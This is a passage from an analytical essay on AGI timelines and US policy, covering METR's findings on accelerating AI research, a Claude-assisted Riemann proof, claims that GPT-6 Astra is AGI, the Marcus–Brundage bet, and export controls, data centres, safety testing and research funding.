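The gap could close quickly if AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation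 implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

That is the best argument for Klein's date to appear since his episode, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Klein's readers had to trust insiders in March 2025, and to a lesser extent they still do. Compounding isn't guaranteed either, since researchers need chips to run experiments, and Wiblin expects a chip shortage to matter more as AI makes research labour abundant.

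### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community confirmed that it is correct. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus had pointed to a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July to one in the 2040s.

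Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it was AGI. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that AGI wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Marcus also pointed out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but didn't generalise to much else.

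The point about human guidance is weaker than it looks. Alpöge chose the direction, but he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he credits Claude with a central step in the argument. Hardly any human could have proved the hypothesis, with or without help, so needing a collaborator doesn't put a system below human level. Marcus's complaint about length is also weaker now. He described a proof of 250,000 pages, but Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a much shorter version that appeared days later.

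Marcus's point about checkable answers is better supported, because the same divide appears in METR's tests and in the AI-run shops. But Lean doesn't account for all of AI's recent results in mathematics. According to Wiblin, an unreleased OpenAI model used ordinary step-by-step reasoning and no mathematical software to disprove a well-known conjecture about distances between points in May 2026. Claude also differs from Deep Blue, which could only play chess, in that it does other work too, including writing most of Anthropic's code.

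### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", but left others to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

Huang did not define AGI. In March he had agreed that AGI was already here in the sense of an AI that could build a billion-dollar company, adding, as Fortune (2026) reported, "you didn't say forever". He also had a lot to gain. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, and that Huang's post promoted the next 400,000 chips. According to the article, Brockman was using OpenAI's standard, systems generally smarter than humans.

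Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) thought the model looked like a real advance, and he felt vindicated because it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar environments. But he expected "loads of problems" on open-ended tasks. Earlier that year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that announcements of AGI confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

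Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7% with the standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for. It finds evidence that Astra has several components of general intelligence, but nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the others. It also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. An internal OpenAI model, not Astra, produced the company's solution to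 the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, although Astra helped verify it. No test of AGI is generally accepted.

Marcus had already co-authored a paper that offers one possible test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts human psychological tests to score ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage the most serious gap.

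The scores rose by 30 points in the 29 months between those two models. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2029, after Klein's window and close to the end of Trump's term. But two points are a very weak basis for a trend, and the average can mask serious gaps in ability. A system that was perfect at everything except forming new memories would score 90% but struggle to do most jobs.

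### The Marcus–Brundage bet

When Marcus responded to Huang, he pointed to a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Forrester accuses him of shifting the test from the scored definition towards superintelligence. The bet predates the definition, so Marcus didn't invent it to get out of a difficult position, but Forrester is right that it sets a harder standard.

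Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins their bet if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, so the evidence below is only suggestive.

| Task | Human level required | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments, and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adult | Unclear; the film has to be new to the system |
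| Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Unclear; the answers have to be reliable |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Unclear; the café's invented floor plan shows that fabrication persists |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Strong, from ARC-AGI-3, though its puzzles are not mainstream games |
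| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Unclear; fluent writing alone isn't enough |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Partial; Claude has built whole apps from one prompt, but "bug-free" is a higher bar |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | The very best | No known success |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | The very best | No known success |
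| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | The very best | Arguable, from the 2026 mathematical proofs |
| Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check | The very best | Strong, from the Lean proofs, but the suggested test is 20 successes on 20 papers from different fields |

A system that could do every task on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would score only six. To win, Brundage therefore needs AI to do at least two of the four tasks at the limits of human ability. Marcus could win even if AGI had already arrived under Buchanan's definition, which Marcus accepted.

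Brundage's most plausible route avoids the books and screenplays but requires the six easier tasks, the conversion of proofs, and a scientific discovery. The discovery would probably cause the most argument. Alpöge's guidance may rule out the Riemann proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution involved about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery.

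The terms let Brundage count a task that nobody has attempted if the judges decide it is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. But his eight tasks can't come from completely separate systems.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If *p* is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner chooses where the full $22,000 goes. This doesn't change the break-even point, provided Brundage would otherwise have given his $20,000 to a charity he liked.

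The odds suggest that Brundage was very confident in 2024, but they don't show Marcus's forecast, because the bet is attractive to him at any probability below 91%, including one close to zero. Marcus and Brundage both warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

### Current forecasts

Marcus has become more specific since March 2025, when he said only that AGI would come someday. In an exchange on X later that year, he told the forecaster Peter Wildeford that they might agree on eight to 15 years, or roughly 2033 to 2040, and that four years seemed "awfully unlikely". In December 2026 he told an audience in Dubai that his number one prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. That prediction covers most of Klein's window, but not January to March 2028.

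The forecasts Klein and Buchanan made in March 2025 are still open. Buchanan's looser forecast, that something like AGI would arrive during Trump's presidency, runs until January 2029.

Two founders of Google DeepMind now give dates close to Klein's, though they mean different things by AGI. Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines this as a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, which is the lower reading of Buchanan's definition. Demis Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could come up with general relativity. He expects AGI in two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026).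 Counting from October 2026, that means late 2028 to late 2029, after Klein's window has closed.

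## Should policy assume that AGI will arrive within a few years?

Officials have to decide whether to allow chip sales to China and what to do about lost jobs before they know whether these forecasts are right. Buchanan thought a government could expect AGI soon without a full plan for it, and should begin with steps that would help in almost any future. On The Ezra Klein Show he called export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, "a robustly good thing" because they buy time. He also wanted institutions that later governments could build on, such as the AI Safety Institute, where federal staff worked with AI companies on risks like hacking and biological weapons.

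Klein thought people who predicted an upheaval should have more to propose. He said nobody could quite explain what to do apart from chip controls, and he asked whether the policy debate was "about anything". Lee, who used to work for Klein, made a similar complaint, asking what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously, as many people want them to.

*The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a post on the forum LessWrong named after the episode, argues that a government would nationalise AI companies or ban their work if it believed their claim that they are about to upend the balance of power. But a government could believe the forecast and still do nothing because it doesn't know what would help. *Difficulties of eschatological policy making*, which summarises an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, points out that rival groups of experts think each other wildly wrong, and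 that officials get little feedback on anything they try.

Marcus objected that chip controls and huge investments in infrastructure "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is nigh", and on the further assumption that LLMs will get us there. He also complained that the episode barely mentioned research, which would be a hedge against either assumption being wrong.

Marcus still supports safety rules. He liked Buchanan's railway example, and in May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed something like the safety review that drugs go through before they reach the public. The opposing view in the episode was that of Vice President JD Vance, who had just told a summit in Paris that people were too risk-averse about new technology.

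### How likely does AGI have to be?

A policy can be worthwhile even if AGI probably won't come soon. Suppose a $1 billion policy would prevent a $50 billion loss, but only if AGI arrives by 2028. The policy breaks even if the probability of AGI by then is 2%, which is the cost divided by the loss prevented.

The case for precautions that take little effort doesn't depend much on who is right about when AGI will arrive, so even someone as sceptical as Marcus could accept them. For example, the Biden administration made the top labs share the results of their safety tests, and Buchanan said some chief executives estimated that this took one day of employee work.

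Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, lists some drastic measures that an imminent AGI might justify, including nationalising labs, limiting the role of foreign researchers and banning certain large models. If AGI is a decade further off, the same measures could stifle the research and cooperation that would make it safer.

The Federation of American Scientists held a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 to look for "no-regrets" actions, according to its *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). One can test Marcus's claim similarly, by asking whether each policy would be worth having in three different futures.

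| Policy | AGI by 2028 | AGI in the 2030s | LLMs are the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Strong case, if the US uses the time well | Weaker, since China has longer to develop its own chips | Some value for cyber operations and intelligence |
| Data centres and energy | Strong case for speed | Power supply stays useful, but today's chips don't | Heavy losses possible on the computing |
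| Safety testing | Yes | Yes | Yes for existing models; new systems need new tests |
| Laboratory security | Yes, urgently | Yes | Yes, though the secrets are worth less |
| Help for displaced workers | Yes, with little time to design it | Yes | Yes, if existing tools replace enough workers |
| Public research | Little time to pay off, except on safety | Strong case | Strongest case |

Marcus is mostly right about the scale of data-centre construction and partly right about export controls. He didn't make his claim about the other four, and it wouldn't apply to them.

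### Are chip controls "robustly good"?

Buchanan's most concrete reasons for the controls don't require AGI. He said more powerful AI would help a country break into foreign networks, analyse what it steals and defend its own systems, and that he wouldn't want China to have that ability if the United States lacked it. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had already run a competition to test what AI could do in this area. He also said the United States collects far more satellite images than its analysts can look at, and that AI could pick out the important ones.

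The timing of the export controls also counts against Marcus's argument. The first controls came in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Commerce Department justified them by citing weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Buchanan already believed in the scaling laws by then, so he may privately have had AGI in mind, but the public justification didn't depend on it.

These narrower reasons don't justify everything Buchanan wanted, though. He wanted to "tighten the screws" on China's computing power generally, but sorting satellite images doesn't obviously require the world's most advanced chips. The case for such broad limits depends on expecting much more capable systems, which is roughly Marcus's point.

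The value of the controls also depends on when AGI arrives. Buchanan cited DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said a shortage of advanced chips held the company back more than money or talent did. His statement is good evidence that the controls slowed a leading Chinese lab, even though DeepSeek bought some chips legally and apparently smuggled others. But the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If that took until 2032, say, the controls would help a great deal if AGI arrived in 2028 but hardly at all if it arrived in 2035.

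Klein raised a different drawback. He thought it "pretty damn antagonistic" to deny China, the other biggest country, the chips for the central technology of the next era, and asked whether this had made China a more intense competitor. Buchanan replied that refusing to sell something isn't a declaration of war, and that he had flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. His trip shows that the two governments could still talk, but the controls may still have harmed the relationship. Calling them "robustly good" is therefore too strong. They have some benefits and some drawbacks in all three futures, and the benefits are much larger if AGI is near.

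### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Buchanan thought AGI would bring "profound economic and military and intelligence capabilities", and that America had to stay ahead. In a footnote, Marcus asked whether a six-month lead would become permanent because of some weapon that nobody could copy or defeat, or would just add a little to GDP. He suspected that rivals would copy almost anything done with LLMs nearly at once.

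At METR's latest doubling rate, a country six months ahead of a rival would have models that could handle tasks about three times as long. That is a big difference, but a rival that keeps pace would have equally capable models six months later. The lead matters most if it grows or if the leader can use it to do something lasting.

A country that was ahead in AI could break into networks and copy secrets that it would still have after its rival caught up. Its lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research, because the country with the better models would improve them faster. Marcus is right that Buchanan described neither possibility in any detail, but Marcus gave little reason to rule them out.

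Defence is harder to do quickly. Buchanan was most worried about old power systems and mainframes, some twenty years old. Owners can't replace all of them in six months, so a short lead in finding security holes doesn't do much to protect them.

Buchanan also wanted to use a lead for safety and coordination, potentially with China, instead of rushing ahead. A temporary lead would be enough for that. But a country that stops for six months to test its systems uses up a six-month lead, so it can't also rely on that lead for military superiority. Buchanan wanted both and didn't say which should take priority.

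Marcus doubts that being first by a few months matters, which is in tension with his own fear that cuts to American science may be "all but surrendering the AGI race" to China. He could reply that losing a research base puts a country years behind, and that a rival can copy a model much more easily than it can train a generation of scientists.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start from an assumption closer to Marcus's. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping the technology from others or on making each model behave safely. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. For example, replacing the old computers that worry Buchanan would help no matter who reached AGI first, and would still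 help against ordinary hackers if nobody did.

### Who pays if the data centres come too soon?

Buchanan said the closest thing to a specific request he heard from the labs was for a lot of energy. President Biden signed an order in his last week or so in office to speed up power and data-centre construction in the United States. One reason was to avoid putting important AI systems in Middle Eastern states that could offer cheap energy. Buchanan also hoped that AI companies would pay extra for clean power, such as geothermal, which would lower its cost for everyone else.

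Those reasons hold up fairly well without AGI, because other customers can use a power station. The computing equipment is a much bigger gamble, since it becomes outdated quickly and its owners need enormous revenue to justify it. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that cumulative investment in US data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. Today's products could justify some of that investment, but Marcus is right that a very large bet on LLMs looks worse if their progress stalls.

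Lindsay, who studies international security at Georgia Tech, thinks a financial crisis caused by a retreat from AI could do more harm to global security than any intelligence explosion. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, but he means a single system that exceeds people in *all* areas, a much harder standard than Buchanan's. His warning about a crash doesn't depend on those odds, because investors can lose a fortune by investing five years too early.

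Some policy arguments rest entirely on AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls it "the argument to end all other arguments", and gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate, arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI is the best hope. If AGI is a long way off, the data centres will still produce emissions, with no AGI to solve the problem.

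AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, hoping for military uses of AI and fearing Japanese dominance, but the program failed to meet its own goals. The parallel is limited because LLMs already have many paying users. Still, it shows that worry about a foreign rival can lead a government to make an expensive mistake about AI.

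The institute is less fair to Klein. It uses his interview to illustrate the idea that government must be taken apart and rebuilt for AGI. But Klein was relaying an argument that people in Washington had made to him about DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. He said he didn't accept it, though he did think the government was too slow to adopt technology.

### Tests, locks and lost jobs

Safety testing is useful in all three futures. Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute worked with companies voluntarily and concentrated on cyber attacks, biological threats and accidents. Its tests are useful even if LLMs never become AGI, because a model doesn't have to be capable of almost every cognitive task to help with an attack. Klein worried that regulation can go too far. He thought many people would say this happened with nuclear power, where frightening accidents led to rules that may have strangled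 the industry. That is a reason to be careful about adding compulsory rules, but the Institute had no such rules to enforce.

Better security at AI labs is nearly as easy to justify. China could get around the chip controls by stealing a model instead of training its own. Buchanan said Biden had offered the labs government help with security in October 2024, too late to build much on it. The main risk is excessive secrecy. Locking up a finished model does little harm to outside researchers, but forbidding scientists to discuss methods would slow the search Marcus wants for alternative approaches.

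Klein's argument about jobs was stronger than his forecast of AGI because it didn't depend on AGI arriving. He pointed to 19-year-olds studying marketing for jobs that he thought AI could already do. New firms built around AI might hire far fewer of them, and unemployment among marketing graduates might triple while the rest of the economy looked normal. Buchanan said any serious response would need Congress, doubted that retraining was enough, and was uneasy about a universal basic income because he believes work gives people dignity.

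Klein wanted "some ideas on the shelf" in case the disruption was severe. Congress could prepare for that without predicting when it would come. For example, it could pass a law that automatically extends benefits when long-term unemployment in an occupation passes a set level. If AI displaced few workers, the law would cost little. AI Now would also want those workers to help decide how employers use AI, and complains that they usually get a token role, if any.

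Klein also thought the government was neglecting the possible benefits of AI. If AI proposes many more drugs, slow clinical trials will become the obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues use the same example, and think people too often identify such bottlenecks without asking how to make testing faster while keeping it safe. Like Klein's jobs problem, this bottleneck can arise well before AGI.

### Marcus's case for research

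Marcus argued that unless AGI is certain to arrive by 2028, the country should put some money into approaches other than scaling. He was alarmed that the Trump administration was cutting scientific institutions just as a Chinese group published promising work on neurosymbolic AI. In 2024, Kannegieter had made the related argument that private labs and public funders should concentrate on problems like hallucination instead of assuming that more computing power would solve them.

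Marcus's preferred policy of funding research is good advice for most futures, but it also relies on an assumption about when AGI will arrive. Of the policies listed, it depends most on AGI not being near. A grant awarded in 2025 might produce a new method in 2032. The method would be very useful if AGI arrives in 2035 but much less useful if it arrives in 2027, except where the research helps people test and control the systems they already have.

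Wrongly assuming that AGI is more than a few years away would cost less than wrongly assuming that it is imminent. If AGI comes early, the public will have paid for some research it didn't strictly need, and that research may still be useful for other things.

### What the US government did

Judging by its decisions on chips, the Trump administration doesn't seem to be trying to gain time before AGI arrives. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25%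 cut. Anyone who expected AGI by 2028 and thought a lead over China would be decisive would have had good reason to oppose those sales.

The Commerce Department's export agency tightened policy again on 16 November 2026, issuing a rule to stop companies in China and other countries under US arms embargoes from getting round the controls by renting computing power elsewhere. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that exporters also need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Lutnick sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The agency skipped the usual public comment, and the rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

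The timing of the Commerce Department's rule on remote access to AI chips owed more to a scandal than to a forecast. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, which had just led to Jensen Huang losing his job at Nvidia. Reports had tied him to an associate at Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The department explained the rule by saying that remote computing shouldn't let anyone get around existing restrictions (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026).

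The rule's reference to "Super Intelligence" chips isn't evidence that officials expect AGI, because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name covers the same technology. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a better definition.

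Marcus had imagined that David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, believed AGI was imminent. But in August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, and that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance. Sacks's point about clustering also supports Marcus's doubt about how long a lead lasts.

Buchanan's hopes for the AI Safety Institute were partly met. In June 2025 Lutnick criticised regulation and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its work on cyber and biological risks. Trump had already ended the requirement to share test results in January 2025, when he repealed the executive order behind it. In September 2026 Vance was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’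 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

In July 2025, Trump replaced Biden's infrastructure order with an order to speed up permits for data centres. The new order continued Biden's policy but dropped the push for clean energy, which Buchanan had counted as one of the policy's benefits.

The administration's budget request did not match what it said about research. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it called for investment in new approaches to AI, arguing that a future breakthrough could change the field as much as LLMs had. This recommendation is in line with Marcus's views. Two months earlier, however, the White House had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computer science, by more than half. The request spared AI research but little of the basic science around it. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026 and gave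 the foundation about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before.
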